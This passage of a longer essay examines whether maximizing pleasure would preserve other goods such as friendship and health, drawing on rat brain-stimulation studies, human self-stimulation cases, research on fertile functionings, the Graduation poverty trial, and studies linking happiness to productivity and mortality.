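In a more recent experiment, rats either preferred sugar to brain stimulation or had no clear preference, depending on the comparison. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, kept five rats at about 90% of their normal weight and gave them 100 free choices a session between sugar pellets and half a second of stimulation. The current ranged from barely rewarding to almost strong enough to produce the fastest pressing. A stronger current didn't significantly reduce the rats' preference for sugar, even when they could get only one pellet at a time.

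These rats could ignore the sugar without starving, because they got their whole day's food a couple of hours after each session. The current was clearly rewarding. Thirteen other rats in the study kept choosing the stronger of two currents for the whole session and hardly slowed down, but they lost interest in sugar as they ate more of it.

McMurray and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from earlier work: their electrodes may have been slightly further from the middle of the brain, their sugar was probably tastier than the ordinary food pellets in older studies, and the severity and timing of food restriction may matter. A result from only five rats can't show that the earlier experiments were wrong, but it does show that hungry rats don't always prefer even a strongly rewarding current to food.

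The design of the choice may also have mattered. McMurray and colleagues made the rats wait five seconds after every choice, so taking a pellet meant missing only one burst of current. A rat that is free to press 5,000 times an hour misses about seven bursts by stopping five seconds to eat. This can't explain everything, because Spies also had rats choose between single rewards, and some still chose the current.

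### Wanting and liking

The Montreal experiments measured how hard rats worked for electrical current to the brain, not how the current felt. Newspapers nevertheless announced in 1954 that the researchers had found a "pleasure area" in the brain, and Olds used similar language.

In Shizgal's account, the brain evaluates a natural reward through several processes at once. One identifies the reward, for example as food or water, another tracks how often it comes, and a third estimates how good it is. An electrode provides a signal that the third process can use but the first cannot, so the rat has evidence that the lever delivers something valuable but no way to tell what it is.

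This fits with an experiment in which Green and Rachlin varied the number of presses required for each reward (*Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*). When food or water required more presses, rats didn't readily replace it with the other, but Shizgal reports that they treated brain stimulation as a good replacement for either. Other evidence also suggests that rats value different rewards on a common scale. According to *Reinforcement or Reward in Learning*, they valued sugar solution together with stimulation more highly than the solution alone.

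The common scale is dangerous for a rat because the current can replace food in its choices while its body still needs the food. A full stomach normally makes food less attractive, but Shizgal thinks that the current acts at a later stage, after the body's needs have affected the estimate. If so, the rat gets no signal that it has had enough of the current.

Shizgal also holds that this signal of value can guide behaviour without the animal being aware of it. The signal might make the rat press the lever without giving it any pleasure.

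The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, the motivation that draws an animal towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. The two usually go together, so lever pressing can't show whether an animal likes a reward or only wants it. Berridge instead measured liking from facial expressions. Rats and human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter.

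Berridge and Valenstein (1991), in *What Psychological Process Mediates Feeding Evoked by Electrical Stimulation of the Lateral Hypothalamus?*, stimulated this brain region in rats, which made them eat more. The rats didn't lick their lips more at a sweet taste, as they should have if the current had made food more pleasant, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust. The current seemed to make them want food without liking it any better.

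Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward*, found that liking can survive when wanting has almost gone. They destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' reward systems. The rats no longer ate on their own and would have starved, but their faces still showed normal pleasure at a sweet taste.

*Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* (2024) provides a more recent example of strong motivation with very little to enjoy. In this optogenetic study, light was used to activate cells in the central amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion and motivation. Rats that weren't thirsty drank more water if drinking turned on the light, and they would even lick an empty bottle to turn it on. Licking shows that the rats wanted the stimulation, but not whether they enjoyed it.

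Berridge's facial measurements also show how much a rat likes the sugar, not how much it likes the current. Some older evidence does suggest pleasure. Norgren mentions that in the 1930s, Erna and Frederic Gibbs tested more than 400 places in cats' brains and found three where current made the cats purr. All three were in the part of the hypothalamus where Olds's rats would later press fastest. But Olds also describes electrode positions where animals pressed rapidly for current but escaped from the box as soon as they could, so their pressing is poor evidence that they were enjoying themselves.

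If the current gives a rat intense pleasure, a hedonist has to take seriously the idea that the rat has a short but very pleasant life, though hunger and an early death would count against that life. If the current produces only wanting, a hedonist has no reason to call the rat well off, and the experiments are a bigger problem for desire-satisfaction theory. Each press satisfies an extremely strong desire, so a starving rat would score highly on a summative theory, as Parfit's addict did.

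Desire theorists can reply that Berridge's "wanting" is narrower than ordinary desire. A smoker may feel a strong pull towards a cigarette while wishing not to smoke. But counting only global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole, doesn't help us interpret the rat experiments, because we can't ask rats whether they have such desires or what they are.

### Electrodes in people

People can report how the current feels, and a few patients have controlled their own stimulation. Olds wrote that such reports were "often confused" but repeatedly positive, though the detailed cases are less clear.

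The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave two patients devices with several buttons, each connected to a different electrode, and described the results in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963). One man, who had narcolepsy, mostly pressed the button for the septal area. It felt good, and he compared it to building up to an orgasm. He never reached one, and he explained that he sometimes pressed frantically because he was trying to. The other man, who had epilepsy, got pleasant feelings from several buttons, but the one he pressed most often irritated him. He kept pressing it because it seemed to bring him close to recovering a memory.

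If Heath had counted only presses, he would have concluded that the irritating button gave the second man the most pleasure. Both men had reasons besides pleasure to keep pressing. Heath later reported that another patient, B-19, pressed up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him, but this man did describe strong pleasure. The case is notorious and hard to interpret because the stimulation was part of Heath's attempt to change the man's homosexuality.

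*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation*, by Portenoy and colleagues (1986), describes the nearest human parallel to the starving rats. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day. She neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her relatives to keep the device from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

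The patient seems to have felt real pleasure, at least at first, and not only a desire for more stimulation. She also wanted to be free of the stimulation, a desire that rats can't report. If only global desires (those about one's life as a whole) count towards well-being, satisfying her desire for more current could make her worse off. She lost several goods to a single source of pleasure, though her illness may have contributed, and one case can't show how common this would be.

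*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a case that turned out differently. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, another part of the brain's reward system. His mood changed within minutes as his doctors adjusted the voltage. At the highest setting he felt wonderful but overwhelmed, and his anxiety rose, so they settled on a lower one. The next day he asked them to turn it up a little because he wanted to be happier, and they refused.

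He didn't control the device or the dose, so we can't tell whether he would have begun to neglect other things. But more current didn't simply make him feel better, so even someone who cared only about the balance of pleasure over distress would have had a reason to stay below the highest setting.

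## Goods that help to produce other goods

Joan has no way to produce pleasure directly. She enjoys an evening with the choir because she can sing, is well enough to go, and likes the people there. If most pleasures depend on other goods in this way, someone who maximizes pleasure has a reason to look after those goods too. How well this protects them depends on how much the goods help to produce each other, which is hard to find out because two goods can occur together without either causing the other.

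### Fertile functionings and corrosive disadvantages

In *Disadvantage*, Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) study how one good or misfortune leads to others in the lives of the worst-off. They use the economist Amartya Sen's term *functioning* for something a person actually is or does, such as being well fed or having friends. A *fertile functioning* tends to lead to other functionings, while a *corrosive disadvantage* tends to cause further disadvantages. In an interview with Politika, Wolff gives drug addiction as an example of a corrosive disadvantage. An addict may lose her home, which makes it very hard to get a job, and without a job she will have little money and probably few close relationships.

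The book opens with Leah, a 25-year-old mother in a small Israeli town. Her family pressed her to marry at eighteen, so she never finished school. Two husbands left her, and the third turned out to have no job and no savings. She is poor, and too depressed to look after her child properly. More money would let her eat better and perhaps go to college, where she could gain skills and self-respect. But her father might forbid it, and if she left home to study she could lose everyone she knows. So money might be very fertile for someone with a supportive family and much less so for Leah.

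Part of Wolff and de-Shalit's evidence came from 98 interviews with disadvantaged people and people who work with them. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the questions were open-ended, the interviewees could comment on the list of functionings, and a third round of interviews served as a check on the second. Wolff and de-Shalit wanted people to theorize about their own needs, and hoped to discover tentative conclusions rather than prove them or get statistically significant results. Interviews like these are a good way to learn what matters to people and what they think led to what, but they are weak evidence about causes, because someone whose life went wrong in five ways at once may not know which misfortune led to the others.

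The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, adopts both ideas and gives examples, including Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. A loan from SEWA, an Indian women's organization, meant she didn't have to go back to him and helped her work, take part in politics, make friends and respect herself more. Nussbaum therefore counts access to credit as fertile in Vasanti's case, and the violence she had suffered as corrosive, since it had damaged her health, her relationships and her ability to plan her life. Elsewhere, education or land ownership may be fertile in the same way.

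Nussbaum also complains that Wolff and de-Shalit don't make it clear whether having friends is fertile or being able to make them is. She distinguishes functionings, which are what a person is or does, from *capabilities*, which are what a person is able to be or do. In Sen's example, a starving person and a fasting person are equally undernourished, but only the fasting person could eat.

If the ability were enough, Joan could stop seeing her friends for a year, spend the time on easier pleasures, and keep whatever benefits friendship brings. She probably couldn't do this for long, because people can lose an ability they have no opportunity to use, as Nussbaum notes elsewhere.

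de-Shalit and Wolff (2013), in *On Fertile Functionings*, reply to Nussbaum. They describe a fertile functioning as an achievement in one area that is likely to have benefits elsewhere, which fits having friends better than being able to make them. Their examples of corrosive disadvantages are drug addiction, homelessness and possibly uncontrollable debt. They think there is a growing case for self-control as a fertile functioning. They also suggest *affiliation*, in the sense of having a supportive network of friends, but say that they only "speculated" about it. So the example that matters most for Joan is also one of the least certain.

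All three want governments to use these ideas to set priorities. If a government can't afford to provide everything at once, Nussbaum thinks it should often start with whatever does the most to help produce other goods. Some poor parents in India, for example, kept their children out of school because the family needed the children's wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more than the lost wages. Parents who had faced a choice between education and food could then have both.

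### Goods that share a cause

Wolff and de-Shalit point out that disadvantages cluster, so the same people tend to do badly in several respects. We would expect this if disadvantages were corrosive, but also if they had a common cause. A violent childhood could make someone more likely to become an addict and also more likely to become homeless, even if addiction never caused anyone to lose their home. Or people could turn to drugs because they have lost their homes.

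Friendship and pleasure raise the same problem. Imagine two towns, Aston and Barton, where the correlation between them is 0.5.

- In Aston, friends make people happier. Raising someone's friendship by one standard deviation raises her pleasure by half a standard deviation on average.
- In Barton, a cheerful temperament leads to both friendship and pleasure, and friendship has no effect on pleasure at all.

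If the scores in both towns follow the bell curve, a survey of friendship and pleasure would find the same pattern in each, however many people it covered. But an experiment could tell the towns apart. If we helped some randomly chosen people make friends, they would become happier in Aston but not in Barton.

Someone who maximizes pleasure has a reason to keep her friends in Aston, but in Barton she can drop them without losing any pleasure and spend the evenings on something she enjoys more. Maximizing pleasure therefore protects friendship only if the two are complements, and we can't infer that they are from a correlation between them.

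In some cases we don't need an experiment to show that one good requires another, because the second is part of the first. Nussbaum thinks that affiliation and *practical reason* (planning one's own life) are part of every other good. People who are well fed but have no say in what they eat are being looked after like infants, so they don't have the full good of being well nourished. Joan can't have the pleasure of making an old friend laugh without the friend. But many pleasures, such as a hot bath, don't involve anyone else, and someone maximizing pleasure could switch to those.

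### Giving very poor families a goat

The best way to rule out a common cause is to give a good to randomly chosen people and see what else improves. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015), in *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, did something close to this with 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. They picked about half at random for the Graduation programme, which the Bangladeshi charity BRAC had designed.

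Each family chose a *productive asset*, something it could use to earn a living. This was usually livestock, and outside Peru it was worth about four to eight goats. Most families also received food or cash for some months, partly so that they wouldn't have to sell or eat the animals. The programme also provided training, regular home visits, help with saving, and some health education or basic health care. The researchers surveyed both groups when the programme ended, which was about two years after the families received their assets, and again a year later.

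The table shows how much better off the programme group was than the comparison group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | When the programme ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Income and revenue | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Saving and access to finance | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Assets | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Consumption | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Food security | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Mental health | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Time spent working | 0.09 | 0.05 |
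| Political involvement | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Women's say in the household | 0.05 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Physical health | 0.03 | 0.03 (not significant) |

Some of these gains are unsurprising because the programme gave families assets such as goats. The gains in mental health and political involvement are more interesting because the programme didn't provide them directly. People reported being happier and less distressed, and most of this improvement remained a year after the visits and payments had stopped. In India, families also earned more from small businesses unrelated to farming or livestock, although the programme hadn't promoted such businesses.

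Because participants were chosen at random, a common cause such as an energetic personality can't explain the differences. So this is strong evidence that giving people some goods can improve several others. It is much weaker evidence about which goods produce the improvements, since families received everything together. They might have been happier because they had more money, because they worried less about food, or because a visitor had encouraged them regularly for two years.

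In Ethiopia, families in both groups were already receiving food support from a government programme, and the Graduation families still did much better, so food support alone can't explain the gains there. In Honduras, most families chose chickens, and many of the chickens died of disease. A year after the programme ended, these families owned less than the comparison group and no longer consumed more. This suggests that the animals were important to the lasting gains elsewhere, though Banerjee and colleagues warn that it is risky to explain a single country's results after seeing them.

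The non-economic effects are small. A year after the programme ended, its effect on income was almost four times its effect on mental health and about nine times its effect on physical health. The programme was also expensive, costing on average about as much as a household had been consuming in a year. If these results are typical, goods help to produce each other, but a large gain in one may bring only small gains in others.

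The trial may also have missed some losses. When the programme ended, adults in the Graduation families were working 17.5 minutes more a day than adults in the comparison group, and a year later, 11 minutes more. Banerjee and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it may well be for people who had too little work. But the extra time had to come from other activities, and none of the ten outcomes measures friendship or leisure.

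### Why a pleasure maximizer keeps some friends

Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, every omitted good ends at its lower bound. The theorem assumes that cutting any other good can free resources for the target. If friendship reduces the resources needed to obtain pleasure, cutting friendship may free none.

Here is an invented example. On a day off, Joan has 16 waking hours. She spends *h* of them on her friends and the rest on things she enjoys, and her pleasure is

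$$P = (16 - h)^{0.7} \times h^{0.3}.$$

Friends don't count towards the target themselves, but they make everything else more enjoyable. She has more to look forward to, and someone to tell about it afterwards. To find the best number of hours, we look for the point where a little more time with friends neither raises nor lowers *P*:

$$\frac{0.3}{h} = \frac{0.7}{16 - h}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = 0.3 \times 16 = 4.8.$$

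Joan's pleasure is then about 8.7. It would be about 6.7 if she gave her friends only one hour, and zero if she gave them none. So even if she cares only about pleasure, she will spend 4.8 hours of her day off on her friends.

Suppose Joan wants to get exactly 8 points of pleasure in as few hours as possible.

| Hours on friends | Hours needed for other things | Total hours needed |
|---|---|---|
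| 8 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 4.4 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 20.5 |

Cutting her time with friends from 8 hours to 4.4 frees more than an hour, as the theorem assumes, but cutting it further has the opposite effect. With only one hour for her friends, she would need 20.5 hours to get the same pleasure, which is more time than she has. The argument for the theorem therefore works only while she has plenty of friendship.

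The formula is too kind to friendship in one respect, because it implies that nobody can enjoy anything without friends. Suppose instead that each hour Joan spends on other things gives her one point of pleasure, and that each hour with friends raises this by a fraction *c*:

$$P = (16 - h)(1 + ch).$$

Without friends, she gets 16 points. Spending a little time with friends lowers her total at a rate of one point an hour and raises it at a rate of 16*c* points an hour, so it is worthwhile only if *c* is greater than 1/16, or 6.25%. If *c* is 10%, the best choice is three hours with friends, which gives her 16.9 points. If *c* is 5%, the best choice is no time with them, because the extra enjoyment in each of her other hours would not make up for the hours spent with friends.

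Someone maximizing pleasure has reason to spend time on friendship only if it increases pleasure by more than the best other use of that time. The small effects in the Graduation trial are somewhat worrying because they suggest that the complementarity between goods may be too weak to meet this condition.

Even strong complementarity protects only the goods that help with the target. If Joan's interest in history takes up evenings and adds nothing to her pleasure, she will still drop it. If she maximized her income instead, and her friends did nothing for it, she would let the friendships go. If friendship really is fertile, her health and confidence might then decline as well. So a good's fertility makes the damage worse when the target doesn't depend on that good.

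Fertile goods often require a sacrifice now and bring benefits later. A family that eats its goat has a good dinner but no milk next year. Joan makes a similar mistake if she spends every Friday watching television instead of going out with a friend.

### Only as much friendship as pleasure requires

A hedonist will say that 4.8 hours is the right amount of time for Joan to spend with her friends, but it is too little if friendship also matters in itself. Suppose each hour with friends adds half a point to the value of her day, in addition to its effect on her pleasure. The value of her day is then *P* + 0.5*h*.

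| | Hours on friends | Pleasure | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing pleasure | 4.8 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| Maximizing overall value | 9.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |

If Joan had been spending nine hours with her friends and switched to maximizing pleasure, she would cut that time almost in half. Her friendships would fall well below their starting level, though not to their lower bound, and her day would lose about 8% of its value. If she had been spending two hours with them, the switch would improve both her friendships and her day.

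This result doesn't depend on the half point. If friendship matters at all in itself, 4.8 hours is less than the best amount. Pleasure peaks there, so it hardly changes if Joan spends slightly longer with her friends. An extra hour would lower it from 8.69 to 8.61, a drop of less than 1%. Someone who cares even a little about friendship for its own sake would accept some of that loss, but someone who only maximizes pleasure wouldn't accept any.

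Joan's friendships would also be insecure. Wolff and de-Shalit think it matters whether people can rely on keeping a functioning, as well as whether they have it now. Nussbaum illustrates this with Vasanti, who had borrowed from her brothers before she got the SEWA loan. Their money had already given her some of the same opportunities, but they could ask for it back at any time. If Joan sees her friends only because they add to her pleasure, her friendships are insecure in a similar way. Suppose she takes up a hobby that she enjoys almost as much alone, so that the exponents in the original formula change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1. The time she spends with her friends then drops from 4.8 hours to 1.6, even though they have done nothing wrong.

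## Whether positive emotion causes health, relationships and achievement

Joan's friendships would be safer if pleasure helped to produce them. A cheerful person may find it easier to make friends, do good work and stay healthy. Maximizing pleasure would then raise some of the omitted goods as a side effect. A correlation between happiness and these goods can't establish that happiness causes them, because friends, success and health also make people happy.

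Lyubomirsky, King and Diener (2005), in *The Benefits of Frequent Positive Affect*, argue that happiness and success influence each other. They define happiness as frequent *positive affect* (pleasant moods and emotions), and they review 225 papers covering more than 275,000 people. Some of the studies measured happiness and success at the same time, while others measured happiness first and success weeks or years later. Other studies were experiments that put some people in a good mood, for example with a funny film or a small gift, and compared their behaviour with other people's.

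The table shows the average correlations, with larger samples counting for more.

| | Measured at the same time | Happiness measured first | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.20 | 0.05 | none |
| Relationships | 0.15 | 0.19 | none |
| Health | 0.32 | 0.09 | none |
| Sociability and activity | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Physical well-being and coping | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Creativity and problem solving | 0.24 | 0.06 (includes helping) | 0.16 |

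The experiments cover only the bottom three rows, which are about behaviour and short-term reactions. Lyubomirsky and colleagues argue that these behaviours and reactions lead to the successes in the top three rows. That is plausible, since a sociable person has more chances to meet a future husband. But they knew of no study that had tested the whole sequence by making people happier for a long time and seeing how their lives turned out.

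The evidence in the middle column is weaker than the review's conclusions might suggest. A correlation of 0.05 means that earlier happiness accounts for 0.25% of the differences in people's later working lives. The correlation is 0.24 if every sample counts equally, so the large studies found a much weaker link than the small ones. The small studies may overstate the link, because researchers are less likely to publish a small study with a disappointing result. But the link may also be stronger than the large studies found, because several of them measured happiness with a single question.

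Happiness can also come before a good outcome without causing it. For example, good social skills could make someone happy at twenty and successful at forty. One 18-month study compared a model in which happiness influenced five other things with a model in which those things influenced happiness. The first model did better on 17 of the 18 predictions where the two differed, but this doesn't rule out a common cause.

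### How a passing mood could have lasting effects

The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's *broaden-and-build* theory explains how brief moods could have lasting effects. People tend to be in a good mood when nothing is badly wrong. Someone who feels safe is free to explore, play and talk to strangers, so she considers a wider range of thoughts and actions than someone who is afraid (the broadening). Exploring also leaves her with skills, knowledge and friends that outlast the mood (the building). Joan might sign up for a sight-reading class because an evening with the choir had cheered her up, and she would still be able to sight-read when she felt miserable.

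There is much better evidence that good moods broaden people's thinking than that this broadening builds resources. In three small experiments, people who had just received a gift chose a greater variety of things than people who hadn't. Resources take much longer to build, and Lyubomirsky and colleagues found little research on whether happy people succeed because of resources they built up during earlier good moods. In one study of 138 people, those with more positive affect were slightly more broad-minded in coping with problems five weeks later (a correlation of 0.19).

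The theory also gives some reason to expect diminishing returns. Once Joan feels safe enough to explore, feeling even better may not make her explore more.

### Good moods and paid work

Laboratory experiments suggest that a good mood can make people work harder for a short time. *Happiness and Productivity* (Sgroi, 2015) describes several that Sgroi ran with Andrew Oswald and Eugenio Proto at the University of Warwick. In the first, 276 students had ten minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could, and were paid for each correct answer. Students who had just watched ten minutes of comedy, which raised happiness by about one point on a seven-point scale, got about 10% more sums right than the others. They attempted more sums but weren't significantly more accurate, so the gain seems to have come from effort.

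In another experiment, chocolate, fruit and drinks raised output by almost 20%. The food itself might have helped, but it can't explain the effect of the comedy clips. A bigger limitation is that the work lasted only ten minutes. The team also found that students who had recently suffered a bereavement or an illness in the family were less happy and less productive, and that this lasted about two years. This is weaker evidence than the comedy experiment, because grief does much more than lower someone's mood.

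*Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (Bellet, De Neve and Ward, 2022) compared the happiness of 1,157 sales workers at 11 British Telecom call centres with their sales over six months. The researchers emailed workers every week to ask how happy they had felt. Workers might be happy because they have sold a lot, so the researchers looked for something that would change people's moods without otherwise affecting sales. They chose gloomy weather seen through a window. Some of the call centres had glass walls, while others had almost no windows.

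Fog, rain and snow lowered happiness and sales in the buildings with many windows, but had little effect on either in the buildings with few. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to gloomy weather lowered happiness by 0.195 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and sales by about 2.6%. If the weather affected sales only through mood, we can divide one by the other:

$$\frac{-2.6\%}{-0.195} \approx 13\% \text{ more sales per point of happiness.}$$

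That is about three extra sales a week for a worker who usually makes 25. Economists call this method *instrumental variables*. In happier weeks, the workers turned more of their calls into sales but didn't work more hours. The effect was larger when they were persuading customers to renew a contract, and there was almost no effect on routine orders.

The assumption about the weather is fairly reasonable, because each call centre took calls from all over the country, so local rain shouldn't have affected the customers. But the division magnifies any mistake. If a dark view from the window also made workers sleepy, and the sleepiness alone reduced sales by 1%, the true effect of happiness would be about 8% per point. Comparing each worker's happier and less happy weeks gives only about 1.4% per point, though Bellet and colleagues think this comparison underestimates the effect.

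A similar study in the United States, *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite. It used rain and the results of local sports teams as sources of good and bad moods at a retailer's nine call centres. A one-point improvement on a five-point mood scale lowered calls per hour by about 1.1, or 15%. Workers in a better mood spent more time off the phone. Their calls weren't longer, and their customers weren't more satisfied.

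This estimate is also shaky. Rain lowered mood by less than 0.04 points, so the estimate for a whole point comes from multiplying the effect of that change nearly thirtyfold. Workers also reported their mood on only about 15% of working days. Still, rain and sport gave similar results, though they have little in common besides their effect on mood.

Coviello and colleagues think the two studies differ because of how the workers were paid. Most of the American workers were on fixed pay, and their output fell the most. A good mood seemed to help the few whose pay depended mainly on performance. British Telecom's sales workers could earn a bonus for meeting their targets, and the Warwick students earned more for correct sums.

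If this explanation is right, a good mood may give people more energy or confidence for whatever they already have reason to do, whether or not that leads to achievement. Someone on a fixed wage may prefer a longer break. Lyubomirsky and colleagues similarly say that a happy member of the Mafia might be more effective than an unhappy one. If Joan cares only about pleasure, she may spend her extra energy on getting more of it rather than on painting.

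Another possible explanation, though it doesn't fit the American data very well, is that a better mood helps people who feel bad and hinders people who already feel good. The most common answer in the British survey was the saddest of the five faces, while 70% of the American answers were "good" or "unstoppable". But the number of calls in the American data fell fairly steadily from the worst mood to the best, with no sign of a peak in the middle.

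### Do happy people live longer because they are happy?

Happy people are healthier, but this may partly be because illness makes people unhappy. In a 2003 study, Sheldon Cohen and colleagues reduced this problem by exposing 334 healthy volunteers to cold viruses. The study, which Lyubomirsky and colleagues include in their review, found that people with a more positive emotional style were less likely to develop a cold. The correlation was −0.14. If half the volunteers had been cheerful and half had caught a cold, a correlation of that size would mean that 43% of the cheerful volunteers and 57% of the others caught one.

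Cohen's team exposed every volunteer to the virus, so cheerful people can't have stayed well just by avoiding it. But the team didn't make anyone cheerful. People who were already cheerful might also sleep better or have had an easier childhood, and either could explain why they stayed well.

Experiments that change people's moods don't have this weakness, but we can learn little from them about lasting health. In several, a funny film or recording raised measures of immune function. Most had fewer than 60 participants, and in the largest, with 85, the correlation was only 0.05. A brief change in someone's saliva or blood also doesn't necessarily make them less likely to fall ill.

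Making people happier for several weeks is a better test. *Evaluation of a Seven-Week Web-Based Happiness Training to Improve Psychological Well-Being* reports a trial with 147 employees, some of whom took an online course while the rest waited. The course raised happiness by 0.93 standard deviations, a large effect, and those who took it also reported less stress. Yet the two groups didn't differ on tests of attention, and only one comparison of stress-related substances in their saliva showed a difference. Only some participants gave saliva, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. People who took the course may also have felt they ought to report being happier.

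Nobody can run a trial like this for thirty years, so evidence about length of life has to come from following large groups. In *Happy people live longer because they are healthy people*, about 6,000 people rated their happiness, and the researchers recorded who died. Over the years that followed, 17.7% of the very happy died, compared with 21.5% of the fairly happy and 47.6% of the very sad. (Only 21 people were very sad, so the last figure is unreliable.)

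After adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, each step up the five-point scale was associated with a 15% lower death rate, so going from very sad to very happy would roughly halve the rate. After further adjustment for social circumstances, habits, and physical and mental health, each step was associated with a 4% higher death rate, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

*Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?* (Liu, Floud and colleagues, 2016) is the largest study of this question. It used data from the Million Women Study, which recruited women in the United Kingdom between 1996 and 2001. Three years after joining, the women rated their health and happiness, and the researchers then tracked deaths through official records. Happiness had no effect on mortality once the researchers allowed for poor health and habits such as smoking. They attribute the link between unhappiness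 and earlier death to reverse causation, in which illness makes people unhappy. For example, a woman with a failing heart may feel tired and low for years before she dies, without her unhappiness contributing to her death.

Unhappiness can shorten a life without having an "independent" effect on mortality. If unhappiness leads someone to drink and the drinking kills her, unhappiness did shorten her life, but an analysis that compares her only with other heavy drinkers will miss this. *Health Effects of Happiness in China* describes two main ways happiness could improve health, by encouraging healthy behaviour such as regular exercise and by preventing the bodily stress reactions that do damage over time. *Unhappiness and mortality*, a study of Thai adults, cites Finnish research that linked unhappiness to nearly three times the rate of accidental injury, through unhealthy behaviour, and to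 seven times the rate of deliberate injury, including suicide.

Adjusting for habits can therefore remove a real effect of happiness, but without adjusting for health, happiness gets credit for differences it didn't cause. In the study of 6,000 people, adjusting for habits alone changed the result only modestly, and each step up in happiness still went with a 10% lower death rate. Adjusting for mental health changed the result more than any other single factor, but this is hard to interpret because unhappiness is part of depression.

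These studies make it unlikely that good moods lengthen life much by acting directly on the body, though good moods could still help by improving habits. The clearest harm the studies report is among unhappy people. Helping someone out of misery may well save their life, but that doesn't mean a contented person would live longer by becoming ecstatic.

### From a good mood to a friendship

A good mood makes people friendlier for a while. In one experiment, men left alone with a woman they didn't know talked to her more and told her more about themselves if they were in a good mood than if they were in a bad one. In others, people who had just found a coin were more likely to help someone or give to charity. Across 17 experiments on helping, the average correlation between good mood and helping was 0.43, with each experiment counted equally.

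The average for sociability and activity was even higher, at 0.51, but it is weaker evidence about friendship than it seems. Two of the six experiments measured how interesting people found a sorting task, and without them the average drops to about 0.44. Some of the others, including the one with the men, compared happy people with sad ones, so part of the difference may come from sad people withdrawing. Joan isn't sad, so those comparisons may not show what would happen if she became even happier.

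The evidence is thinnest for relationships. Lyubomirsky and colleagues found few or no studies that measured people's happiness first and their friendships later, and almost nothing on whether putting people in a good mood makes them more popular. The evidence on marriage is a little better, since people who were happy in college tended to have more satisfying marriages years later. But many of these studies relied on people's own descriptions of their relationships, and cheerful people may describe the same marriage more favorably.

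A pleasant evening probably makes someone more likely to start a conversation at the bus stop, but nobody has shown that it leads to an extra friend a year later.

The experiments also don't account for time taken away from other parts of life. People who found a coin didn't have to give up time with friends to find it. Suppose Joan spends ten hours a week with her friends, then moves one of those hours to an easier pleasure. This cheers her up and makes her better company, so each remaining hour does 5% more for her friendships. Those nine hours do as much for her friendships as 9.45 hours did before, so her friendships still suffer. For them to benefit, each hour would need to do more than 11% more.

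### Very high moods

Nearly all of this evidence is about ordinary moods, which are well short of what someone who maximizes pleasure is aiming for. The happy people in these studies feel mildly or moderately good most of the time, and Lyubomirsky and colleagues report that how often people feel good predicts their happiness better than how intensely they feel it. In a survey of 41 countries, most of the 14% of people who gave their lives the highest possible score had still felt some negative emotion in the previous few weeks.

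Extending the results to such a person leads to strange conclusions. British Telecom's workers averaged about 4 out of 10 for happiness. If each point raised sales by 13%, a worker who went from 4 to 10 would more than double her sales. The simpler comparison of the same workers' better and worse weeks implies that the same rise in happiness would increase sales by about 9%. The weather changed people's happiness by only a fraction of a point, so we can't tell from it which figure is nearer the truth, or whether sales would start to fall at some point.

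Pleasure and success could in principle keep raising each other without limit. Suppose each extra point of pleasure adds 0.3 points of friendship, and each point of friendship adds 0.3 points of pleasure (the figures are invented). One extra point of pleasure then comes back as another 0.09, which comes back as about 0.008, and so on. The total is

$$1 + 0.09 + 0.09^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.09} \approx 1.10.$$

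The loop adds only about a tenth to the original gain. The gain would grow without limit only if the product of the two effects were 1 or more, and the small correlations in these studies give no reason to expect that.

The best-known evidence on the upper range is the 2007 study *The optimum level of well-being*, by Oishi, Diener and Lucas. The happiest people in it did best in close relationships but not in income or education. If great happiness does hold people back at work, one reason may be that the happiest are too sociable, as Lyubomirsky and colleagues suggest for achievements that take a long time. Joan, for example, might be out with the choir when she could be studying for a promotion. Very happy people may also see less reason to change their lives.

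The dip in income could instead come from the way people answer surveys. Suppose income rises with true happiness, so that people at 5 earn £42,000, people at 9 earn £50,000 and people at 10 earn £52,000. Now suppose that a quarter of those who answer "10" are really at 5 and carelessly give the top answer to most questions. The average income of people who answer "10" is then £49,500, which is lower than for people at 9. These careless respondents might also give their relationships top marks. That would help explain why the happiest seem to do best in relationships but not in income, which is harder to exaggerate by ticking the highest box.

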